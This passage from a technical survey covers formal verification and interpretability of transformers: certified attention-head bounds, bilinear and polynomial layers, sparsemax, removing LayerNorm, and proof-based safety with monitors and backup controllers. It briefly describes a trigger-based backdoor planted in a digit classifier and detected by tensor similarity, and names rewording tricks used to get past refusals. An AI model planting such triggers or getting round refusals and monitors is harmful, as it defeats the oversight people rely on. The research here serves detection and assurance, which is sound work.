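The definitions apply to any activation function, but the verifier can answer every query exactly only if the network is piecewise linear. With GELU, a verifier that bounds the two copies separately would give a nonzero bound on the difference between their outputs even if the network and its circuit were identical. The proof can still succeed once splitting brings that bound within the tolerance δ, so curved activations slow such proofs but don't rule them out. The main obstacle for language models is the limited size of the networks that verifiers can handle.

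### Certificates for attention heads

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to certify the behaviour of individual attention heads in GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters. They asked whether, over a perturbation ball, the same token always gets the most attention, whether chosen tokens together get at least a given share, and how much the spread of the attention can vary.

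Their method represents a set of vectors as a polynomial zonotope. An ordinary zonotope contains all the points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …

where c and the g's are fixed vectors and each α can be any number from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of the α's. If a query and a key both equal α, the method stores their product as α² and can use the fact that it is never negative, which linear bounds on the product miss. Multiplying two polynomials gives another polynomial, so the product of queries and keys introduces no error as long as the queries and keys are themselves polynomials.

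Zhang and colleagues store the polynomial exactly, but they estimate its maximum with a fast formula that bounds each term separately and can overestimate it. For α − α², the formula gives an upper bound of 1, while the true maximum is 1/4.

The question about the most-attended token doesn't require softmax, because the token with the highest score also has the highest weight. The other two questions need a relaxation of softmax, which Zhang and colleagues tighten by requiring the weights to sum to 1. They also relax LayerNorm and GELU. In BERT-tiny, the first attention layer comes before any of these relaxations, so its scores are exact polynomials. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before every attention layer, so even its first-layer scores include an error term.

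Zhang and colleagues tested two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 0.10 and 0.1, which earlier research had identified as duplicate-token heads. Such heads attend from the second occurrence of a word to the first. The researchers wrote 60 sentences that each repeat a name, and let every coordinate of every token vector change by up to ε. At ε = 0.0005, they certified that head 0.10 kept the same most-attended token in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for head 0.1 in only one. At ε = 0.001, they could still certify this for head 0.10 in 57 sentences, and at ε = 0.002 in none.

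They describe this difference as invisible when one inspects single inputs, but ordinary inspection already separates the two heads. On the original sentences, head 0.10 attended to the earlier name in all 60 cases and head 0.1 in only 36. A missing certificate also doesn't prove that a head is unstable, although the bounds in this layer are fairly tight. Unlike inspection, the certificates measure how much the input can change before the guarantee is lost.

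The table shows results for more heads and for later layers. The attack combines random sampling with a search for counterexamples, so the share of cases where it finds none should be an upper limit on the share that a sound method can certify.

| Model and attention layer | ε | Certified | Survived the attack | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
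| GPT-2 Small, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium, second | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 0.0% |

The results for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) come from three texts, which took about 45 minutes each. Those for the third layer of GPT-2 Small come from a single text.

A head with stable attention isn't necessarily important. Zhang and colleagues removed the head with the steadier attention from a toy model with two heads. Accuracy under attack then averaged 84.5% over 20 seeds, compared with 78.5% when they instead removed the head with the smaller gradient.

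### Why most of these certificates are not proofs

The method Zhang and colleagues ran does not support soundness beyond the first layer, although they write that all their certified results are sound. They replace all the earlier layers with a linear approximation at the original input, plus an error term. To be sound, the error term has to cover the largest change in the derivatives anywhere in the perturbation ball. They have no tight formula for that maximum, so they estimate it by measuring the change at 30 points, taking the largest value and enlarging it with safety factors.

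The largest value at 30 points cannot exceed the maximum over the whole ball, and it may be far smaller. For eight tokens of GPT-2 Small, the ball has 6,144 dimensions. Suppose the change in the derivatives were the absolute value of the sum of 6,144 numbers, each between −1 and 1. Its maximum would be 6,144, but the largest value at 30 random corners would typically be around 200, so a safety factor of 2 would be far too small. Real networks may behave better than this example, but a proof would have to show it. Compact proofs become loose because they must allow for all the errors adding up in the same direction, and the sampled estimate is tighter because it assumes this doesn't happen.

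A formula based on how much each layer can stretch its input also gives a sound upper bound on the error. On a four-layer toy transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of this bound. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that their estimate is safe, but an estimate that was too small would also be far below the bound. Using the bound instead of the estimate would make the error term at least 75 times as large, which would probably eliminate most certificates in the later layers.

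Zhang and colleagues' results include false certificates. With a safety factor of 1.5, the attack changed GPT-2's next word in two cases that the method had certified. The researchers then raised the factor to 2 and found no more contradictions in 450 tests of model outputs, but choosing the factor to remove known failures doesn't establish that it is large enough. With the new factor, the method certified GPT-2 Small's next word for 20 of 50 texts at ε = 0.002. That result also relies on an estimate, made from 20 sampled points, of how far the model's final vector can move.

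Some of the other tables also contain contradictions. In the last layer of the toy transformer, the method certified the most-attended token in 34 of 40 cases at ε = 0.005, but only 32 survived the attack. If both numbers refer to the same cases, at least two certificates are false. The discrepancy is much larger for the share of attention on chosen tokens in GPT-2 Small's first layer. At the same ε, the method certified 410 of 480 cases but only 215 survived, so the attack refuted at least 195 certificates. Zhang and colleagues present the higher certified rate as a strength of their method. The first layer doesn't use the sampled error term, so the fault must lie elsewhere, either in the certificates or in how Zhang and colleagues compared them with the attack.

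The certificates for the most-attended token in the first layer are more reliable. They don't depend on sampling, and their rates stay below those of the attack. But they cover only very small changes. In BERT-tiny, even the two closest token vectors in the vocabulary differ by 0.030 in some coordinate, which is 15 times the largest radius in most of the tests.

In one experiment on BERT-tiny's first layer, Zhang and colleagues used real rewordings. For each of three groups of five paraphrases with the same number of tokens, they built a set containing all five and every mixture of them. They certified the most-attended token at 43–57% of positions for one head and 0–57% for the other. Here the attention scores are exact polynomials, and determining which token receives the most attention doesn't involve softmax, so the method needs neither a relaxation nor a sampled estimate.

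## Models rebuilt so that exact methods apply

The methods so far analyze a trained model as it is and no longer work when its components become too difficult. Another option is to change the model. One approach removes the exponentials from a modern language model but keeps the multiplications, which turns the network into a polynomial. A second replaces the curved components with piecewise linear ones, so that solvers built for ReLU apply. In tests on models with up to a few billion parameters, such changes have usually reduced performance only slightly. The resulting guarantees are still narrow, because stacking layers makes the polynomials enormous and because attention still multiplies varying quantities together after the curved components are replaced.

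### Bilinear layers as symmetric matrices

Dropping Swish from SwiGLU leaves a bilinear layer, P((Wx) ⊗ (Vx)), where the matrix P maps the products back to the original size. If w and v are the rows of W and V for one hidden unit, that unit computes

(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ

Each output of the layer is therefore a sum of products of two inputs with fixed coefficients:

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The numbers Bₖᵢⱼ form a third-order tensor, which is a table with three indices where a matrix has two. Now choose an output direction u, such as the direction that raises the score of one digit in an image classifier. Adding up the tensor's slices with weights uₖ gives a single matrix Q, and the output along u is Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, replacing Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ by their average changes nothing, so we can take Q to be symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and perpendicular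 eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length 1, which gives

u·y = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to interpret layers from their weights, without running them on data. The decomposition of each layer is exact for all inputs.

The smallest interesting case is a layer that computes x₁x₂. Its symmetric matrix has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so

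x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

For the inputs 1 and 2, this gives 9/4 − 1/4 = 2. The formula is exact for every input, whereas freezing one factor of a product gives a formula that is exact only at one input. Most people would still find "x₁ times x₂" easier to read than a difference of two squares.

A verifier can use the eigenvalues to find the largest value of u·y over all inputs of length at most r, which is r² times the largest eigenvalue if that eigenvalue is positive. For x₁x₂ with r = 1, the maximum is ½, while interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. Dropping every eigenvector whose eigenvalue lies between −μ and μ changes the output by at most μr², so a shortened explanation of the layer has a certified error bound. The maximum is harder to compute over a box than over a ball, for the same reason that attention scores are hard to bound over a box.

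### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues began with image classifiers that have one bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and their eigenvectors often looked like pen strokes. Two eigenvectors for the digit 5, for example, detect its horizontal top stroke at different positions. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit hardly affected accuracy. In a model trained without added noise, some eigenvectors gave weight to pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Pearce and colleagues used these pixels to build a pattern that makes the classifier fail, without running the classifier.

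Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge in which researchers had to work out the rule behind a classifier's labels. The classifier answered "true" for images similar to a particular picture of a 1, or to its negative. Others had solved the challenge using several methods, a hint and the original data. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the hidden picture. The task suits the method unusually well, because the squared product (e·x)², where e is the eigenvector and x is the input, is large when x resembles either e or its opposite.

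The outputs of a language model's middle layer have no obvious meaning, so Pearce and colleagues took output directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few active features out of many. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they found a feature that becomes active when a negation such as "not" coincides with negative sentiment, and then promotes positive words. Two of its eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, as in x₁x₂. Negation or negative sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel.

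The paper acknowledges that this example was cherry-picked. The two eigenvectors together had a correlation of only 0.66 with the feature's activation, so the readable part of the exact formula is an approximation. The layer's formula comes entirely from the weights, but the directions that make it readable come from an autoencoder trained on data, so the quality of the approximation also depends on the autoencoder. In one test, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation for such two-eigenvector approximations from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

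On the same kind of stories, a model with about 30 million parameters reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model's loss. The losses were practically identical with equal training time, because bilinear layers ran faster. In Shazeer's earlier comparison, the bilinear layer also came close to SwiGLU.

Fine-tuning can also gradually remove Swish from an existing model. Pearce and colleagues used the variant x·σ(βx), which is ordinary Swish when β = 1 and the straight line x/2 when β = 0. They lowered β from 1 to 0 while fine-tuning TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned with Swish, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion used very little data compared with the 3 trillion tokens in TinyLlama's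 original training.

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports cases where bilinear layers perform worse than SwiGLU and GEGLU, and proposes a new gate activation intended to match them while keeping a weight structure similar to that of bilinear layers. But with any nonlinear activation in the gate, the layer is no longer a sum of pairwise products of its inputs, so the exact formula would no longer apply.

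### Stacking polynomial layers

Suppose one bilinear layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁², and the next layer multiplies them. The output is the single term x₁³x₂, but a layer-by-layer decomposition hides this. It writes the second layer as (h₁ + h₂)²/4 − (h₁ − h₂)²/4, then writes h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ each as a weighted sum of two squares. This gives four eigenvectors in the first layer. The second layer combines the squared projections of the input onto these eigenvectors, then squares the results.

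Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) chained decompositions in this way through a digit classifier with two bilinear layers in *Weight-based Decomposition*. With d dimensions, each eigenvector leads to up to d more in the layer before it, so L layers give up to dᴸ first-layer eigenvectors for every output. At their usual 300 dimensions, that is up to 90,000 for two layers and 27 million for three. They thought the procedure alone was unlikely to be useful for very large models or realistic models with attention.

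A layer-by-layer decomposition also doesn't show which directions matter to the final output, because a later layer may ignore a direction that looks important in an earlier one. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) therefore analysed all the layers together in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. A network with L bilinear layers is a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. The tensor representing the whole polynomial is usually too large to write out, but the layers' smaller tensors fully determine it. Their algorithm uses these smaller tensors to calculate how strongly each direction between two layers contributes to the complete tensor, then drops the weakest directions.

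They tested it on a three-layer network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. The network effectively used between 83 and 229 dimensions at each of four points when judged layer by layer, and between 2 and 13 when judged as a whole. Removing about 70% of its dimensions did not reduce its accuracy. Networks with one to four bilinear layers reached 84–87% accuracy, 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below equally deep ReLU networks.

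Dropping directions comes with a proven error bound, but the bound is on the tensor. If the tensor changes by a fraction ε of its size N, the output can change by up to

εN|x|^(2ᴸ)

where x includes a constant entry of 1 that the network appends to its input. With three layers the exponent is 8, so for an input of length 2 the last factor is already 256. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss to future work and expect deeper models to be harder to interpret. Their network may have been an easy case. About 90% of the weight in its first two layers involved the constant entry, so these layers mostly added features together and rarely multiplied them.

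### Attention without softmax

Attention can become a polynomial too. Bilinear attention gives each head two sets of queries and keys and uses the product of the two scores as the attention weight:

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

These attention weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. Each score has degree 2 in the token vectors, so the weight has degree 4, and multiplying it by a value gives degree 5. Stacking two such layers gives degree 25. With only 100 input numbers, the full tensor would have about 10⁵⁰ entries per output.

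Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that some questions about this tensor can be answered exactly even though nobody can write it out. They defined a similarity score between two polynomial networks, computed layer by layer from the weights. The score equals 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. It can therefore show that two networks with very different weights compute the same function up to a positive factor, even on inputs that no dataset contains.

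They tested this on a backdoor, which they created by further training a one-layer digit classifier after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9. The classifier learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its test accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. The table shows how clearly several measures separated the versions of the classifier from before this training from those after it. Each number is the average similarity within these two groups minus the average similarity between them.

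| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity can be used without knowing the trigger, but it needs clean earlier versions of the model for comparison. A score slightly below 1 is also hard to interpret, because the score reflects an average over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, and two networks can score very close to 1 but still differ sharply on a rare input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' largest example is a language model with two bilinear attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

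*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) provides the main evidence on performance at larger scale. Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. When softmax attention was also replaced with bilinear attention, the model needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. Riggs puts the true difference anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better, partly because bilinear attention added 10% more parameters. At the size of GPT-2 Small, the polynomial models did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax at that size.

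Riggs's models also normalize their queries and keys. This involves a division, so the models aren't polynomials from end to end, but they still fall under decidable polynomial arithmetic. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors in this field.

### Sparsemax and early exact verification

The piecewise linear route replaces softmax with sparsemax, which picks the set of non-negative weights summing to 1 that lies closest to the scores. The solution has a simple form:

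aⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − τ)

The threshold τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, τ is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. As long as the same tokens keep positive weights, τ is a linear function of their scores plus a constant, so sparsemax is piecewise linear. It also gives low-scoring tokens zero weight, which softmax never does.

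Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, used sparsemax to compute exactly how far an input must move before a small transformer changes its answer. The transformer predicts from one second of driving data whether a car is about to leave its lane. It has about 1,600 neurons, ReLU feed-forward layers and a normalization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Binary variables record the order of the attention scores and which attention weights are positive. The products of queries and keys, and of attention weights and values, remain as quadratic constraints. The solver Gurobi splits the variables' ranges until its upper and lower bounds nearly agree, so the result is exact to within a small tolerance.

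Sparsemax was about as accurate as softmax on this task. With one layer, the sparsemax model got 98.3% of the lane predictions right and the softmax model 98.0%. Verification with a plain encoding was slow, even though only the last of ten time steps could change. It took 39 minutes per input on average, and some inputs hit the one-hour limit. Better bounds on sparsemax, and a search that starts with small changes and moves to larger ones, cut the average to under four minutes.

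A ReLU network of similar size without attention gave the same answer under every allowed change for all 100 inputs tested, while the transformers did so for 69. An incomplete verifier couldn't have shown which kind of network was more fragile.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Normalization made certificates from the early transformer verifiers almost useless. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from trained GPT-2 models. They replaced each standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which turns LayerNorm into a linear map plus a constant. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned after each change. They also penalized differences in size between token vectors at different positions. The table gives the loss on held-out web text,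 with an equally fine-tuned ordinary model for comparison.

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small made one interpretability method exact. Researchers often estimate an attention head's direct effect on the output by freezing the final normalization scale. This estimate was off by 49% on average in the original model and had no error in the model without LayerNorm. Attribution patching, a faster and rougher way to estimate the effect of swapping activations between two texts, did not become more accurate. Its errors evidently come from other nonlinear components.

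GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 on The Pile, a more varied collection of texts, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Its median loss was nearly normal, so a few sequences must have caused almost all of the increase. The problem disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out texts containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, such as control characters. Removing LayerNorm removes its limit on the size of a layer's input. A model rebuilt to make proofs easier may therefore behave worse on the unusual inputs that a proof should cover.

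The altered models were also overconfident, and the training runs sometimes failed. Baroni and colleagues tested only the GPT-2 family.

### A GPT-2 rebuilt for a solver

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) combines these changes in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The model uses sparsemax instead of softmax and LeakyReLU instead of GELU. LeakyReLU returns x for positive inputs and a small multiple of x for negative ones. After training, Somani removed all 25 LayerNorms in much the same way as Baroni and colleagues did.

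| Model | Loss on web text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 design | 3.134 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 |
| The same, after removing LayerNorm | 3.206 |
| Ordinary design with piecewise linear normalization | 3.318 |

LeakyReLU barely raised the loss, so almost all of the first increase comes from sparsemax. Removing LayerNorm added only 0.0087. The complete redesign raised perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, by about 7%. Training with a piecewise linear normalization from the start performed considerably worse. In a tiny test model with this normalization, half of the inputs lay so close to a boundary between two pieces that the solver returned "unknown".

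The remaining obstacle is the two kinds of product in attention. Somani reports that encoding them for a solver is intractable at GPT-2's width of 768, and therefore replaces the relevant attention heads with small programs. Each program assigns attention weights by a fixed rule based on which tokens appear and where, for instance by choosing an earlier quotation mark. The weights are then constants for any prompt, and both kinds of product disappear.

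### One circuit on 1,280 prompts

Somani searched the rebuilt model for two circuits, one that closes a quotation with the right kind of mark, single or double, and one that closes square and curly brackets, then tested each candidate on new prompts. In three rounds, the bracket circuits got 247 of 256 prompts right, then 255 of 256, and finally all 512, but the last circuit kept all 144 attention heads. The final quote circuit, with 17 connections, missed one prompt of 512. Both tasks require the same steps, so the circuits seem to differ because the model spreads each behaviour across its parts differently.

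Somani then stopped looking for an exact circuit and built one. Two heads in the quote circuit became programs, and only the matrices with which those heads read and write values could change in further training. Everything else stayed frozen, so training couldn't create a new way around the programs. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections:

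embedding → first feed-forward layer → program head → output

The check covers 1,280 listed prompts and takes 67 seconds using exact fractions. On every prompt, the circuit picks the correct mark, and irrelevant changes to the text make no difference. Every connection is necessary, since removing any one changes the answer on 640 prompts. The answer also stays the same under any small change to the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Because LayerNorm has been removed, the correct mark's lead is a linear function of that vector plus a constant, so the worst-case formula from linear bound propagation is exact here. The smallest safe radius was 0.015.

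Only the last property covers infinitely many cases, and it concerns a vector near the end of the computation. Checking the others amounts to running the circuit on each listed prompt without rounding. Somani claims nothing beyond the list, and found an input outside it on which the circuit fails. The circuit runs with the rest of the model switched off, so the check doesn't cover the full model.

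The proof also doesn't explain why the full model closes quotations correctly. Before installing any programs, Somani removed the two heads, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so it has another way of doing the task, which remains in the final version. The proof covers a mechanism that Somani installed, for one task, in a model built for the purpose.

### Converting larger models to ReLU

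GPT-2 XL is small by current standards. For larger models, most of the evidence comes from researchers who want ReLU for its speed. ReLU sets many values to exactly zero, so a computer can skip the multiplications that involve them.

Small models are easy to convert to ReLU. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) converted GELU models with one pass through the training data, which lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The switch had little effect because training had already pushed most GELU inputs below zero, where GELU returns values close to zero and ReLU returns exactly zero. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), models with 1.5 billion parameters reached the same loss with ReLU as with Swish, though the Swish models did slightly better on tasks.

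The cost may grow with size. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compared average benchmark scores for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Activation in use | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | Swish | 45.4% | 51.5% |
| ReLU | ReLU | 44.1% | 48.6% |
| Random mix of both, then ReLU | ReLU | 45.1% | 50.9% |

Training with ReLU alone lowered performance by 1.3 points in the smaller model and 2.9 in the larger one, but the mixed method recovered more than three quarters of the drop in both. The larger drop in the larger model is consistent with *Training nGPT*, where squared ReLU fell further behind SwiGLU as model size increased, although SwiGLU was up to 5% slower to run.

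The largest conversions are in *Turbo Sparse* (2024), which replaced SwiGLU with dReLU in Mistral-7B and Mixtral-47B and then continued training on 150 billion tokens. dReLU applies ReLU to the outputs of both linear maps before multiplying them. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) summarizes research on such conversions as showing minimal loss of performance.

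These conversions help verification less than you might expect from the name ReLU. A verifier can drop a dReLU unit if it can prove that either factor is negative, but otherwise the unit is still a curved product, as in ReGLU.

### Why developers might not adopt these designs

Developers choose architectures for performance, and a few percent of a frontier training run is a lot of money. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that developers would have no incentive to use polynomial models at scale unless the models performed competitively, though the researchers would still value them as test beds. Riggs doubts that anyone would deploy a frontier model whose design scaled, say, 50% worse.

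But developers do change these components when they see a benefit. *PowLU* (2026) replaced SwiGLU in training runs with 7.9 and 124 billion parameters to avoid its extreme values. NVIDIA has used squared ReLU throughout its Nemotron 3 line. A design that is easier to verify could therefore spread if it were also faster or more stable.

The commercial case for these designs varies. ReLU outputs many zeros, which can be skipped to save computation. Bilinear attention is attractive for long texts because its computation can grow in proportion to the length of the text, while that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length. The case for bilinear feed-forward layers is weaker. Their outputs grow quadratically for negative inputs as well as positive ones, so they are likely to worsen the extreme values that led developers to clamp or replace SwiGLU.

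A developer might well accept 5% more training cost for a strong guarantee about a whole model, but no one has yet obtained such a guarantee for a rebuilt language model, even at the size of GPT-2 Small. Riggs thinks smaller, specialized models are more promising for tasks such as driving, where failures are expensive and a company might pay for reliability. Liao and colleagues' lane-departure transformer is an early example. It has only 1,600 neurons, but checking it took minutes per input.

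## What this means for assuring frontier models

Nobody has yet proved how a frontier language model will respond to a whole set of possible inputs. A tempting explanation is that these models are not ReLU networks. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Exact methods need piecewise linear networks.
2. Frontier models are not piecewise linear.
3. Sound approximations don't reach the size of frontier models.
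4. Assuring a model requires guarantees of this kind.

If all four were true, nobody could formally assure a frontier model.

Only some exact methods need piecewise linearity. Splitting neurons until no error remains requires it, but there are also exact methods for polynomial networks. Verifying networks with curved activations to within a small tolerance is no harder in the worst case than verifying a ReLU network exactly.

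The large open-weight models, whose designs are public, are not piecewise linear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their strongest models, but if those models use softmax attention, that alone would stop them from being piecewise linear. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how much sound approximations can verify and on what assurance requires.

### How far apart the sizes are

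| Network | Parameters | Main nonlinear parts |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ReLU |
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP | 68,000 and 76,000 | ReLU, softmax attention |
| VGG16 | 138 million | ReLU, max pooling |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 375 billion | SwiGLU, attention, RMSNorm |
| DeepSeek-V4, largest model | 1.6 trillion | clamped SwiGLU, attention, RMSNorm |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | SiTU-GLU, attention |

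Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as VGG16 and 37 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. These ratios are only a rough guide to difficulty, which also depends on how much of the input can vary. Kaulen and colleagues list an image-generation benchmark with networks of up to 68 million parameters, some containing vision transformers. Its properties let only five input numbers vary, whereas changing a single word of a prompt changes hundreds or thousands of numbers.

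Computing a sound bound for a very large network is possible. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) ran CROWN on a ReLU network with about a billion weights, nearly all of them in one layer. The weights take up 4 GB, but the calculation needed 27 GB for a batch of 2,048 inputs, mainly because a verifier also stores the coefficients of its bounds.

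Splitting the matrices between two graphics processors halved the memory used on each. In deeper networks, however, this method relied on interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds, which changed the final bounds by more than 700 on one network with 256 neurons per layer. Another way of splitting the weights left the bounds unchanged but saved only 34–39% of the peak memory. More hardware can therefore solve the memory problem, but it doesn't tighten the bounds.

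Using only ReLU activations in a frontier model would help exact verification less than the argument suggests. With ReLU in place of GELU, GPT-2 Small would evaluate about 737,000 ReLU neurons on a 20-token text, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Allowing an early word to change could leave a large share of them undecided, and each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check. The model would also still contain the products in attention, which alone were too much for Somani's solver at GPT-2's width.

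Even if a designer removed those too, the result would be a ReLU network thousands of times larger than any in the competition. The best current tool fails to solve more than a third of the problems in a benchmark of hard but small ReLU classifiers. A complete method would exist for the larger network, but probably nobody could run it to completion.

### What there is to prove

Verification requires a set of inputs and a condition on the output, both stated mathematically. Both are easy to write down for ACAS Xu, but neither is easy for a chatbot. In ACAS Xu, the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and the condition compares the scores of a few manoeuvres.

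Verification usually covers a small ball around the vectors that represent a text. Such a ball often contains no text except the original, as in the BERT-tiny tests. People who want to get around a refusal change the text itself, for example by rewriting the request as a scene in a novel, translating it or pretending to be a doctor. No known formula describes every text that makes the same request.

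The output condition is at least as difficult. A list of dangerous drug combinations can help a nurse or a poisoner, so whether it is harmful depends on facts outside the text. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, concede that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. They instead use programs that can check any reply. One looks for any of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. Another is a trained classifier that scores toxicity, with a cutoff of 0.5.

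A proof about such a check is limited by the check's own errors. A simple text search would miss an email address written with the words "at" and "dot", and a toxicity classifier also makes mistakes. These limits would remain even if the language model used ReLU.

Some requirements have exact definitions, for instance that a model never prints a certain password or uses only approved tools. But an ordinary program can usually enforce these by checking each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to prove anything about the weights. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the check.

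### Proving things around the model

The strongest case for proof-based safety starts from the same observation. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system's behaviour satisfies the specification in that model. This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the network, because the proof can be about what happens to the network's proposals. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends this approach, but not every use of formal methods in AI safety.

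For example, suppose a neural network decides every minute how much water to add to a 100-litre tank, up to 10 litres. A monitor lets the network act only while the tank contains 90 litres or less. Above that level, a backup controller adds nothing. The tank can never overflow, because the network can raise the level to at most 100 litres and the backup controller never raises it. This holds for every network, whatever its size and activation functions.

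Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the same arrangement of main controller, monitor and backup controller as a target for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the largest programme of this kind. Where a proof about a learned controller is infeasible, Ammann suggests training a second network as a certificate, such as a function that falls at every step until the system reaches a stable state. Finding such a function may be hard, but checking it takes far less work.

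ARIA has recently narrowed its ambitions. It originally planned to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a phase of machine learning research because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids.

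In May 2026, Ammann added that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Neither reason implies that the mathematics failed. Still, the programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where AI helps to prove things about software, rather than on controlling powerful AI itself.

Critics doubt that the approach extends from tanks and firewalls to the risks that worry people most. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proving something about a model of the world does not prove it about the world itself. The tank proof assumes that water enters only through the pipe, so it no longer holds if it rains. An engineer can list such exceptions for a tank, but the world model for an AI system that talks to millions of people or designs molecules would have to include human psychology or biology.

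Ammann partly accepts this. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine. The programme also aims to express limits such as a maximum probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Such a limit is useful only if someone can define the harm and model its causes, and nobody has done this for open-ended conversation.

### Searching the replies to one prompt

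BEAVER, by Wadhwa and colleagues, also avoids the activation problem, but does so by running the model as it is instead of analysing its layers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER uses these probabilities to bound the total probability of replies that satisfy a given rule.

Suppose the rule is that a reply must not contain a certain private address. The search might start like this:

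- The first run of the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 70%, "The" 20%, and all other first tokens 10% together.
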